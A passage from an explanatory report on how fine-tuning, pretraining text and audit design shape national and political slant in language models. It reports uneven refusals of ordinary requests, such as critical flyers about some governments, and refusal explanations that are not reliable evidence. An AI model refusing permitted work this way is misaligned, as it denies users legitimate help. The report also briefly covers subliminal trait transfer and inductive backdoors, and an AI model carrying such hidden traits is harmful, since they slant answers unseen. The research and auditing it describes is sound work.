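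Their replication on Google's Gemma 3 12B gives a stronger reason for caution. Training on right-leaning economics answers moved that model 0.039 to the right, but training on accurate answers about food safety moved it 0.032 in the same direction. Compared with that unrelated set, the right-leaning answers had almost no effect, while the left-leaning answers, which moved Gemma 0.087 to the left, had a clear one. The researchers trained each Gemma copy only once, so nobody knows how much these figures would vary with another random seed.

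In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5 32B on opposite datasets of about 100 examples each. One copy was trained to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and the other to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, but they gave similar answers to nine political questions fixed in advance, and both copies' answers differed from the original model's.

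The original model, for example, almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, while both copies sometimes gave 1. If Terry had trained only the Southern copy, a rating of 1 would have looked like a regional stereotype. He suggests that the examples may simply have taught both copies to express opinions, or made them less coherent.

However, a hundred examples about taste can give a model a political lean. Graham and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4.1 to prefer country music and another to prefer pop, indie and hip-hop. On a German voting-advice questionnaire, the country-music copy agreed 89 percent with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the Bundestag, compared with 24 percent for the original model and 18 percent for the other copy. Terry's result may differ because the sports answers gave only team names, whereas the music answers gave reasons, such as a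 dislike of "filthy" lyrics. If so, a demonstration that praises a nation could affect a model's answers on other topics more than one that just uses that nation's name for an island.

Accuracy doesn't make a comparison set neutral either. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets of facts, removed the little political content they found, and trained models of three sizes on each dataset, with five different splits of the data. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average.

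Fulay and colleagues checked whether writing style could explain the lean, using a simple model based only on three-word sequences. Style might explain it for one dataset, which language models had written, but not for the other three. The source of the lean remains unknown. A team that trains its comparison copy on "plain facts" should therefore measure how the training changes that copy instead of assuming it has no effect.

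### Could a lean pass through unrelated data?

A model's traits may also pass into text that has nothing to do with them, which is called subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and remove any output that contains anything but numbers. They then train a student model on what remains. The student sometimes names cats as its favourite animal, although it has never seen the instruction about cats.

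If national standpoints spread this way, checking the wording of demonstrations wouldn't be enough, because even the mathematics and code that Qwen wrote for NVIDIA's dataset could carry one. But Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile in open models. It disappeared when they trained the whole model, and with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model, it appeared only when the add-on was neither too small nor too large.

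The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one test with Qwen2.5 7B, the original model answered "wolf" 8.9 percent of the time. A student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model biased toward wolves answered "wolf" 50.4 percent of the time under the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9 percent of the time with no system prompt.

Nief and colleagues report that earlier work found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains those models. Their own tests covered favourite animals, trees and bands, so they don't show whether a model could pass on a view of a border through a set of sums. For now, checkers' time is better spent looking for visible framing in history and travel answers. Researchers can reduce the risk in their own experiments by generating the answers with a model from a different family,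 as Graham and colleagues did.

### Experiments that vary the country

One recent experiment varied the country, though with opinions instead of factual accounts. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) trained copies of six open models on German or Mexican answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, using the same training settings for both countries. They then asked the models about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people, none of which appeared in the training data.

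Training on Mexican data brought the models' answers closer to the Mexican average by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not help the models reproduce differences between groups of Mexicans, such as old and young, and an overall score that includes those differences fell by 0.010. National data can therefore move a model slightly towards a country's average answer without teaching it how people in that country disagree.

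Training that changes a model's survey answers may not change its prose. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes training a model to match survey respondents' multiple-choice answers. Training on almost any topic improved the match on other topics, but the model's free-form answers did not visibly change. Since users mostly ask open questions, a test of national framing needs to include them as well as multiple-choice ones.

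*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested Gemma 3 12B and three models built on it, including Lapa, intended for Ukrainian users, and Saiga, intended for Russian ones. The models had to divide 100 percent between two opposing positions on each of ten disputes, such as whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation. When the researchers asked in Russian for a detailed analysis, Saiga gave the position that contradicts the Kremlin's an average of 78 percent, compared with 70 percent for Gemma and only 50.5 percent for Lapa.

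That is the opposite of what one would expect from the models' intended audiences, but it is weak evidence about framing in their training examples because the developers had used different datasets, which may have differed in subject, quality and amount of Russian text. Kamińska and Klynina could only guess what the datasets contained. The comparison does show that a checker can't infer a model's slant from the country it was made for.

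The researchers asked each question five times and got identical percentages, because they had set the models to always choose the most likely word. Repeating a question this way doesn't replace repeating the training. The wording of the question also changed the results. In Russian, Gemma gave the "distinct nation" position 35 percent when asked for a detailed analysis and 75 percent when asked casually.

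Other research examines different stages of training. One experiment continued a model's pretraining on state-coordinated Chinese news, and Bladon and Bent, among others, have compared base and chat models. Neither kind of study isolates the effect of how demonstrations are framed.

### Predicting how far framing spreads

If framing does spread, a team may be able to predict how far. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or excessively flattering answers on one subject and measured how often the habit appeared on others. The two rates usually followed the relationship

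$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here *p* is the share of answers that show the habit, on new subjects or on the trained one. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and about 84 percent becomes 1. The researchers estimate α and β from several training runs. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a habit that appears in 50 percent of answers on the trained subject would appear in about 31 percent on new subjects, and one that appears in 84 percent would appear in about 54 percent.

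For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted models from different families. Lines fitted to four models predicted the fifth model's flattery very well and its unsafe answers less well. Flattery spread almost completely to new subjects, while unsafe advice usually spread less, so national framing would need its own measurements. With those measurements, a team could estimate how much the framing would spread to travel questions from its rate on history questions alone.

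### A new view or a different character?

A model may change its answers without adopting anything like a view. Its pretraining text contains many writers whose opinions are correlated, such as economists who favour low taxes and oppose environmental rules. The model may learn from a few hundred demonstrations which kind of writer to imitate. It would then answer a question about policing as that writer would, even though no example mentioned the police.

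Experiments with narrow, harmless facts fit this explanation. As Terry recounts, Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Their paper, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), also used former German names of cities and again found a broad change of persona. A follow-up should test rival names that are both in use today, such as Falklands and Malvinas.

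Graham and colleagues found similar signs. A copy trained to praise classical music in the voice of a snobbish professor moved right on some subjects and left on others, as such a character might. A copy trained on false, mystical advice about food safety suggested that only a few dozen people might have died at Tiananmen Square. It seems to have learned to reject established accounts in general, though an auditor who saw only that answer might suspect Chinese training data. Training also changed some choices that weren't opinions. Right-trained copies were more likely than left-trained ones to choose "clockwise" and "starboard".

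They also put five training examples into the original model's prompt, with an instruction to keep the same perspective on all topics. Left-leaning examples reproduced most of the shift that fine-tuning had caused on other subjects, so the original model could already infer a left-leaning character from a few examples. Right-leaning examples reproduced almost none of the shift caused by right-leaning fine-tuning. That training must therefore have done something more, perhaps by weakening the model's usual resistance to such answers.

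The model may also be tailoring its answers to the user. If the Falklands examples trained it to treat its users as British, it might give the account that British users would be likely to prefer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) has a test that could help detect this. It asks the same question about the war in Ukraine in each side's vocabulary, replacing "Russia's unprovoked invasion" with "Russia's special military operation", to see whether the answer follows the user's wording.

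Researchers could ask each trained copy the same questions with neutral wording, with each country's wording, from a user who mentions living in London or Buenos Aires, and under different system prompts. If the framing changed with the user's apparent nationality, that would suggest the copy was basing its answers on a guess about the user. If the framing disappeared when the system prompt assigned another role, the copy had probably learned to play a character. Framing that stayed the same across all these variations would be the best evidence that training had changed how the model describes the world more generally.

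*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model with no system prompt can make the effects of later training under another prompt spread more widely. Two products trained on the same slanted examples could therefore differ in how much framing their users see, depending on earlier training and on the prompts the developers chose. An auditor should test a finished product with the system prompt it uses for real users, and then without it.

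## Comparing the answers of models from different countries

People choosing between finished models can rarely retrain them, so they usually audit them by asking questions and comparing the answers. The result depends on which questions the auditor asks, in what language and format, and on who scores the answers. Two careful auditors can therefore reach seemingly opposite conclusions about the same model.

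### Asking 19 models about public figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) ran one of the broadest audits, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*. They asked 19 models about 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures, in as many of the six official United Nations languages as each model supported. Six of the models were American, four Chinese and three Russian. The others came from Europe and the Middle East.

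The first prompt asked for information about a person, as in "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, the researchers showed the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of that person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They also tagged each person with political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each of the 61 tags.

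The first prompt resembles what ordinary users type and gives no hint that anyone is looking for opinions. The second prompt is less convincing because a model that has learned to praise a leader may rate its own praise as neutral, which would hide the slant in its writing.

To compare languages, the researchers took each score and subtracted the tag's average across all languages, then the language's own average. Suppose supporters of China score 0.70 in Chinese and 0.60 in English, on a scale from 0 to 1. If answers in Chinese rate everybody 0.08 higher, only 0.02 of the gap is specific to China's supporters, but an auditor can't work this out by asking only about China.

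After the correction, answers in Chinese were relatively favourable to China's supporters. Answers in English, French and Spanish favoured people associated with human rights, equality and environmentalism, while answers in Russian were more critical of the West.

Answers varied with the developer's home region too. Russian models relatively favoured people tagged with nationalisation and traditional morality. They also favoured both supporters and critics of the United States, which the researchers call somewhat contradictory. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest.

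Buyl and colleagues then compared Chinese models asked in Chinese with American models asked in English. The people the American models rated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those the Chinese models rated much more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Models from the same country also differed from each other. Google's model described people associated with progressive social values more favourably than xAI's did, while xAI's was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's leaned more towards China and Russia, and Alibaba's more towards the United States and Europe. Auditors who test only one model per country could easily attribute a company's outlook to the whole country.

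*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the study has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. One of the researchers, Tijl De Bie, told Dolan that the effects may be fairly small on their own but could matter because so many people use these models. The models tested date from 2024, so the findings about particular companies may be out of date. The list of people also includes too many Westerners, especially Americans, and too few Africans.

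### Separating language from origin

Comparing Chinese models in Chinese with American models in English changes both the models' country of origin and the language. A better design is to test every model in both languages, as in this invented example, where scores run from −1 (most critical of China) to +1 (most favourable).

| | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| American model | −0.4 | −0.3 |
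| Chinese model | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The American model in English and the Chinese model in Chinese differ by 0.6. When both models are used in English, they differ by 0.3, and switching the Chinese model to Chinese adds another 0.3. But switching the American model to Chinese adds only 0.1, so the effect of language depends on the model. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) audits these four combinations of model and language with questions on both American and Chinese issues.

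The testing company Vals AI found a similar pattern when it asked Chinese, American and other current models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China (Ozerov 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). Most models gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the differences between languages were much larger in Chinese models than in American ones. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) also reports more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when the prompt is in Chinese.

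Simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, also drew slightly more favourable answers than the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The models may have tailored their answers to the user's apparent location.

Ozerov tested this by adding a system prompt that said the model was deployed inside a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan. Another version mentioned a company without a location, which helps to separate the effect of the country from that of a business setting. Telling models that they were in the United States generally reduced their lean towards China. Some models also gave more favourable answers when told they were in mainland China rather than the United States.

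### Free answers and fixed choices

For each of the 109 historical events in their dataset, Salnikov and colleagues required models to choose one of two countries' accounts, call both wrong or misleading, or call both equally correct. They tested two American models, a Chinese one, and GigaChat-Max, from Russia. These are the results for events involving the United States and China.

| Model | American account | Chinese account | Both wrong | Both equally correct |
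|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (US) | 81.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 28.6% | 23.8% | 4.8% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31.0% | 21.4% | 9.5% | 38.1% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71.4% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 14.3% |

The Chinese model did not favour China's account, and the Russian model, GigaChat, chose the American account almost as often as GPT-4o mini did. In answers about events involving the United States and the Soviet Union, GigaChat preferred the American account 64 percent of the time. Guessing either model's preferences from its country of origin would have misled a buyer.

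The percentages are less precise than they look because they come from only 14 events, with three answers about each. GPT-4o mini's 81 percent is 34 of 42 answers, but three answers about the same event will usually agree. If they always did, the result would be equivalent to about 11 of 14 events, and the true rate could plausibly be from 52 to 92 percent. Qwen's apparent preference for the American account rests on four answers.

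Small changes to the prompt also made a large difference. GigaChat chose the American account 71 percent of the time, but only 14 percent when the researchers told it which country held each account. Its answer of "both equally correct" rose from 14 to 62 percent. The same model could therefore be described as pro-American or even-handed, depending on whether the accounts had labels. When told to answer as a "Chinese patriot", all four models chose China's account at least 92 percent of the time. Asking for an unbiased answer had a much smaller effect.

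A model might also choose an account because it is better written. Language models drafted some of the accounts, which the researchers then reviewed and partly rewrote. If the American accounts were more moderate in tone, a model might choose them for that reason. This risk would be smaller if readers from each country approved their own side's account.

Questions with fixed choices are easy to score, but they don't show which names, verbs or facts a model would use in its own answer. They can also change the model's behaviour. When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, the results changed, sometimes substantially, and the models more often reasoned about what response was expected. The gap between simplified and traditional characters was much larger in multiple-choice questions than in free answers.

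### What counts as leaning towards China

Ozerov explicitly defines an answer as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions and narratives, portrays the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or sides with government authority on a question of values. The scale runs from −1 to +1.

The score therefore measures how far a model's answers are from a political standpoint, not how accurate they are. "China has the world's longest high-speed rail network" is favourable to China and correct. A model whose answers often included this fact could score higher than one whose answers never did, though neither would be wrong. A very low score doesn't show that a model is neutral either, because a model could reach −1 if all its answers were critical of China and left out anything favourable.

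A Chinese auditor could build a scale from the opposite standpoint, and the models might come out in nearly the same order, but the midpoint would mean something different. Readers can safely use the Vals scores to compare models with one another, but zero isn't necessarily the fair answer.

Chinese models were less uniform on this scale than their reputation suggests. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash replied "Yes" and called the violations extensively documented. Some models from other countries occasionally repeated Communist Party narratives. South Korea's Solar Pro 4 and the American model Laguna S 2.1 both come above several Chinese models in the main chart, which appears to run from most to least pro-China.

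The lean appeared mainly in the models' answers rather than in refusals. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. China's limit on refusals gives developers a reason to train models to answer this way, but the answers alone can't show that the limit caused the pattern.

Asking only about China may also miss part of the effect. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Central European research institute CEIAS, tested Chinese models with questions about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. Some models often recited China's official positions instead of answering, sometimes without mentioning the country in question.

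Results from a chat window also don't necessarily apply to agents. When Ozerov ran Chinese models inside coding-agent software, they typically refused less and endorsed official positions less often. A company that plans to use a model as an agent should test it in agent software.

### How to count a refusal

The auditor has to decide what score a refusal gets. Vals lets readers score it as 0, as +1, or not at all. Mixed answers always score 0. If *P* answers lean towards China, *C* are critical and *R* are refusals, out of *N* in total, the average score is

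$$S=\frac{P-C+rR}{N}\qquad\text{or, without refusals,}\qquad S=\frac{P-C}{N-R}$$

where *r* is the score given to each refusal. Here are two invented models that each received 100 questions.

| Model | Pro-China | Critical | Mixed | Refused | Refusals score 0 | Refusals score +1 | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.33 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 28 | 2 | +0.10 | +0.12 | +0.10 |

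Model B looks more pro-China under two of the methods, and Model A under the third. All three scores are arithmetically correct. A refusal to discuss the Tiananmen killings suits the Chinese government, which is an argument for scoring it +1, but a model may also refuse because it avoids politics in general. Leaving refusals out is also a problem, because it limits the score to questions the model answers readily.

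*Model Audit*, an online update to the study of state media control, compares a model's answers in Chinese and English only on prompts that the model answered in both languages. In the original method, a judge compared the two answers, and a refusal typically lost to a real answer. A model that refused in one language could therefore seem to hold different views in the two. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 percent of the prompts in at least one language, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 percent, often citing policies of non-interference when asked about leaders outside China.

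Early coverage of DeepSeek focused on its refusals to discuss Tiananmen or the detention of Uyghurs, according to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026). The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere a broader set of 145 questions about Chinese politics. They found that the Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors. Answer length is worth recording because a short answer may leave out information in a way that is easy to miss.

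The simplest precaution is to report refusals in a separate column and give the average score under each method. If the ranking changes with the method, as it does for the two invented models, the auditor shouldn't publish a single ranking.

### Do chatbots criticise Western leaders more?

In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reported on *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content. Not all of the study's results match the headline.

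The Board tested ten models from six companies. Half of the questions were about five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other half were about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

| Request | Places that permit criticism | Places that punish criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Write a critical flyer or satirical poem | 14% refused | 34% refused |
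| Give a yes-or-no opinion of a leader or government | 41% refused | 41% refused |
| Should I support them? | More often "yes" | More often "no" |
| Are there good reasons to join a protest against them? | More often "yes" | More often "no" |

The first row supports the headline, if "Western" can include Japan and Taiwan. The third row points the other way, since models that gave an opinion were more likely to recommend supporting governments that permit criticism. The fourth row is ambiguous, because a model can advise against protesting out of concern for the protester's safety or out of approval of the government. When models advised against protesting in the restrictive places, 57 percent of their explanations mentioned "risk", compared with 12 percent for the permissive ones.

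Meta's Llama 4 Maverick would seem to favor authoritarian governments if judged by its refusals, but their critics if judged by its opinions. It refused 30 percent of the requests for flyers and poems about restrictive places and none of those about permissive ones. Yet whenever it gave an opinion on whether to support an authority in a restrictive place, it answered no.

Refusal rates also varied widely between models. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused to write a critical flyer or poem. GPT-5.2 refused requests about permissive and restrictive places at almost the same rate, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 1 percent of those about permissive places and 30 percent of those about restrictive ones. In some refusals, Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. The Board warns that such explanations aren't reliable evidence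 of why a model refused.

Local laws don't explain everything either. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet refused 47.5 percent of requests for critical material about Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places. Taiwan protects free speech, so the model may have been avoiding a subject that is sensitive abroad. With only five places in each group, the audit can't separate the effect of a law from other traits that restrictive countries share.

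In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to answer 39 questions adapted from opinion polls, on a four-point scale, about the leaders of 197 countries. In English, the models generally rated democratic leaders higher than authoritarian ones, but their ratings of authoritarian leaders were higher in Mandarin than in English.

The two studies are compatible because one mainly measured willingness to write an attack and the other measured approval. A model might rate a foreign king poorly and still decline to write a leaflet against him.

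Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked models to name role models of a given nationality, a question that didn't sound political. The models often named authoritarian figures, even though the same models rated such leaders lower when asked directly in English. The models may have treated "role model" as meaning "famous person". But a pupil who asks for a Libyan role model and gets Muammar Gaddafi will read the answer as a recommendation, however the model would rate him when asked directly.

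Neither study measured national framing as such, because neither examined how models describe events.

### Choosing and checking the judge

Audits of free-text answers usually rely on a model judge, whose instructions can influence the result. The judge prompt in *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, a LessWrong post, lists refusals, omissions and answers in line with "CCP/Chinese-biased ideals" as forms that bias may take. A judge with these instructions will look for one country's slant and may overlook another's. A better prompt would ask which country's account, if any, an answer follows, and let the judge name the country.

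In the original study of state media control, GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models. Buyl and colleagues had each model rate its own text. In both studies, two models' scores could differ partly because their judges differed.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues took more precautions when they classified role models as democratic or authoritarian. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the main classification, then had three other models, two of them Chinese, classify a tenth of the figures again. Agreement was high, with a kappa of about 0.80. Two people also reviewed 100 of the classifications. Native speakers had checked the Mandarin translations of the prompts, because differences caused by a clumsy translation can be mistaken for an effect of language.

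The Oversight Board's reviewers agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had refused, with an alpha of 0.964, and the software matched their decisions 97 percent of the time. Identifying a national standpoint is much harder, and high agreement on refusals doesn't carry over to it. An audit of framing should therefore report how well its reviewers agree on national standpoints.

### Why a test for false claims can miss framing

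The most reassuring evidence comes from tests using state propaganda. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

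This suggests that someone who asks a leading chatbot about a piece of Russian or Iranian disinformation will probably get a correction, and that asking the chatbot is safer than using a search engine.

Chinese models did badly on an earlier, similar test. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that NewsGuard gave five of them ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media, and that they repeated or failed to correct the claims 60 percent of the time. That figure counts avoiding a question the same as repeating a falsehood. With only ten claims, it also depends heavily on which ones the testers chose.

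In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. But CAISI didn't test for any other government's narratives, so the comparison can't show whether the American models repeat the US government's.

These tests all need a statement that the testers can call false or misleading, and a correction to compare with the answer. National framing may involve neither. If a user asks about a fabricated report that a Taiwanese minister has fled abroad, a model could reply, "The report is false, and the Taiwan authorities have denied it," and pass the test. But "the Taiwan authorities" is Beijing's usual term, which it uses to avoid saying that Taiwan has a government.

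A model with no national slant can also repeat a false story because its web search found only the website that invented it. Improving the search would fix that, but would do little about the phrase "the Taiwan authorities", which the model may have learned in training.

| | Test for false claims | Test for national framing |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Statements known to be false | Ordinary questions, mostly with true answers |
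| Reference | A correction | Accounts from at least two countries |
| Typical failure | Repeats the claim | Uses one side's names or leaves out its opponent's main point |
| Possible result for the Beijing travel answer | Pass | Praise of the nation |

Ozerov also found official language in nonpolitical work. In some tasks, models inserted the Chinese government's terms implying that Taiwan is part of China, as did OpenAI's latest image model. A user checking a document's layout may not notice a place name and could send the document to a customer in Taipei.

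Even then, the auditor has to be careful about inferring where a model's wording came from. A model asked to list countries for a registration form may include "Taiwan, Province of China". The international standard for country codes uses that wording, following the United Nations, so the model could have learned it from thousands of ordinary web forms. The wording still reflects one side's position, but it is poor evidence that the developer used Chinese demonstrations.

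Routine tasks are fairly easy to add to an audit. The auditor could ask each model for 50 forms, shipping tables and map captions, repeat each request several times, and search the results for every name each side uses. The tasks should include the Falklands, Kosovo and Kashmir as well as Taiwan, because an audit that covered only Taiwan would miss national framing in other disputes.

### A checklist for judging an audit

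Some shortcomings matter only for certain conclusions. An English-only test is enough for a company whose staff and customers use only English, but not for a claim about how a model describes China in general.

| What to check | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Reference | The auditor calls answers biased without stating whose account they were compared with |
| Choice of questions | All the questions concern one country's sensitive subjects, and none are routine tasks |
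| Language and origin | Each model answered only in its home language |
| Translation | Nobody fluent in both languages compared the questions |
| Format | The conclusion is about prose, but the models only chose between fixed options |
| Product | The report omits the model's version, the date or the system prompt, or tests the bare model and draws conclusions about the app |
| Refusals | They are part of an average score, and the report doesn't show the result without them |
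| Judge | It shares a developer with a model under test, or its instructions name the expected slant |
| Human checks | All the reviewers come from one country, or they checked only refusals |
| Sample size | The report counts repeated answers as if they were separate questions |
| Models per country | One company's model stands for a whole country |
| Headline | It describes approval, but the test measured refusals or false claims |

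## Finding which stage of training is responsible

An audit of a finished model can reveal a national lean without showing which stage of training introduced it. Anyone who wants to remove the lean needs to know the stage, because pretraining text, demonstrations and preference data usually come from different places and are checked by different people. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about where national leanings come from. One traces Chinese state media into pretraining text and then into models' answers. The other, whose title begins "It's the Humans, Not the Data", finds little national lean in most base models and a clear one after post-training.

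### State media in pretraining text

Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and five colleagues published *State media control influences large language models* in Nature in May 2026. The paper reports six studies of state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or curates, whoever publishes it. The researchers had two collections of such text from China: about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping.

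Study 1 compared both collections with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public set of web text for training models. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86 percent of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

About 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate was 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, it was close to the average. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

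The 1.64 percent is about 41 times the share of documents from the Chinese Wikipedia website. This comparison is uneven because it counts state text wherever somebody copied it but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text the same way, the ratio fell to 12.

AI companies rarely publish their training data, so Study 2 tested what commercial models had memorised. The researchers gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The state phrases had more varied endings in web text than the ordinary ones, which should make them harder to guess, so memorisation is the better explanation. However, a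 model can complete a slogan without following the slogan's account of events in its answers to open questions.

### Adding scripted news to a model

Study 3 is the only one of the six that changed a model's training text. The researchers continued pretraining three separate copies of Llama 2 13B, which had originally been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on government-scripted news and another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched for year, length and broad topic. They trained the third on ordinary Chinese web text, excluding documents that resembled state-coordinated media.

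All three copies then went through the same fine-tuning, mostly in English, so that they could answer questions. A version of Llama 2 without the extra pretraining received the same fine-tuning and served as the reference. A model judge compared each copy's answers with the reference model's on 144 Chinese-language questions about China.

After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. After 64,000, it answered that China is a democracy when asked whether the country is an autocracy, while the copy trained on ordinary web text called China an autocratic state.

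All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. The difference between scripted and unscripted news is better evidence that government scripting matters, because both sets of articles came from newspapers under state control. But the topics were as broad as "local politics", so the two sets may have covered somewhat different events.

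The result probably overstates the effect in a commercial model, because the scripted news came at the end of pretraining and text used late in training tends to influence a model more. The effect also became smaller when the researchers translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese, so post-training can weaken a lean from pretraining even when nobody designed it to. The main result held for the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

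### From China to 37 countries

The scripted news changed the model's answers more in Chinese than in English. If commercial models had learned from similar text, their answers should be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. In Study 4, GPT-3.5 answered the same questions in both languages, and the researchers translated each pair of answers into one language to hide the language of the prompt. Nine research assistants chose the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance. Vals AI later found a similar gap between languages in newer models.

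Study 5 repeated the comparison with about 950 questions that people had typed into a chatbot or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Answers in Chinese again leaned further towards China. The researchers also read 98 chatbot conversations about Chinese politics. In nearly half, the user wanted a text written, such as a school essay. Any framing in such a text can reach readers who never used the chatbot.

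Study 6 covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its national language. Models answered questions in that language and in English about each country's leaders and institutions. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour those in power.

This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. For example, developers may do less post-training in Turkmen than in Swedish. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive and argue that the influence of state media best explains the results of all six. That is reasonable, but Studies 4 to 6 all examined finished commercial models, and outsiders can't inspect how companies post-trained them.

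### The same tests on newer models

Most of the models in the article were out of date by the time it was published, so the team repeated several studies with newer ones. *Memorization Evidence* reports that ten newer models completed state phrases more often than the older models did. The comparison is rough, because the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without commenting on it. *Model Audit* reports that all nine newer models it covers answered more favourably about China in Chinese than in English.

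*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the researchers in Good Authority, shows that the link with press freedom also held for GPT-5.5. The team again left out questions that the models refused to answer. *Cross-National Audit* reports refusal rates of 2.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 33.6 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Comparing a model's answers across languages also misses any lean that the model shows in all of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese-prompted answers about China won only 59 percent of the comparisons with its English ones, which could make it look like one of the least affected models, but the gap was small because its English answers were already strongly favourable. They described China's legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models within the same language. On that measure, DeepSeek V4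 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with odds about 40 times the average model's.

### How to question a base model

To find the stage at which such a lean appears, Bladon and Bent compared the base and chat versions of seven open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three came from Western companies (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI).

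Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers used a forced-choice probe. In one scenario, a military aircraft from country A enters the airspace of country B, which shoots it down. A calls the intrusion a navigation error, and B calls it deliberate. The model has to pick the country that acted more justifiably, and the researchers read the probability it gives to each letter. When China is one of the countries, the score is

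$$s=\log P(\text{China's letter})-\log P(\text{the other country's letter})$$

The score is the log-odds of choosing China. A score of 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and −1 means the same odds against it.

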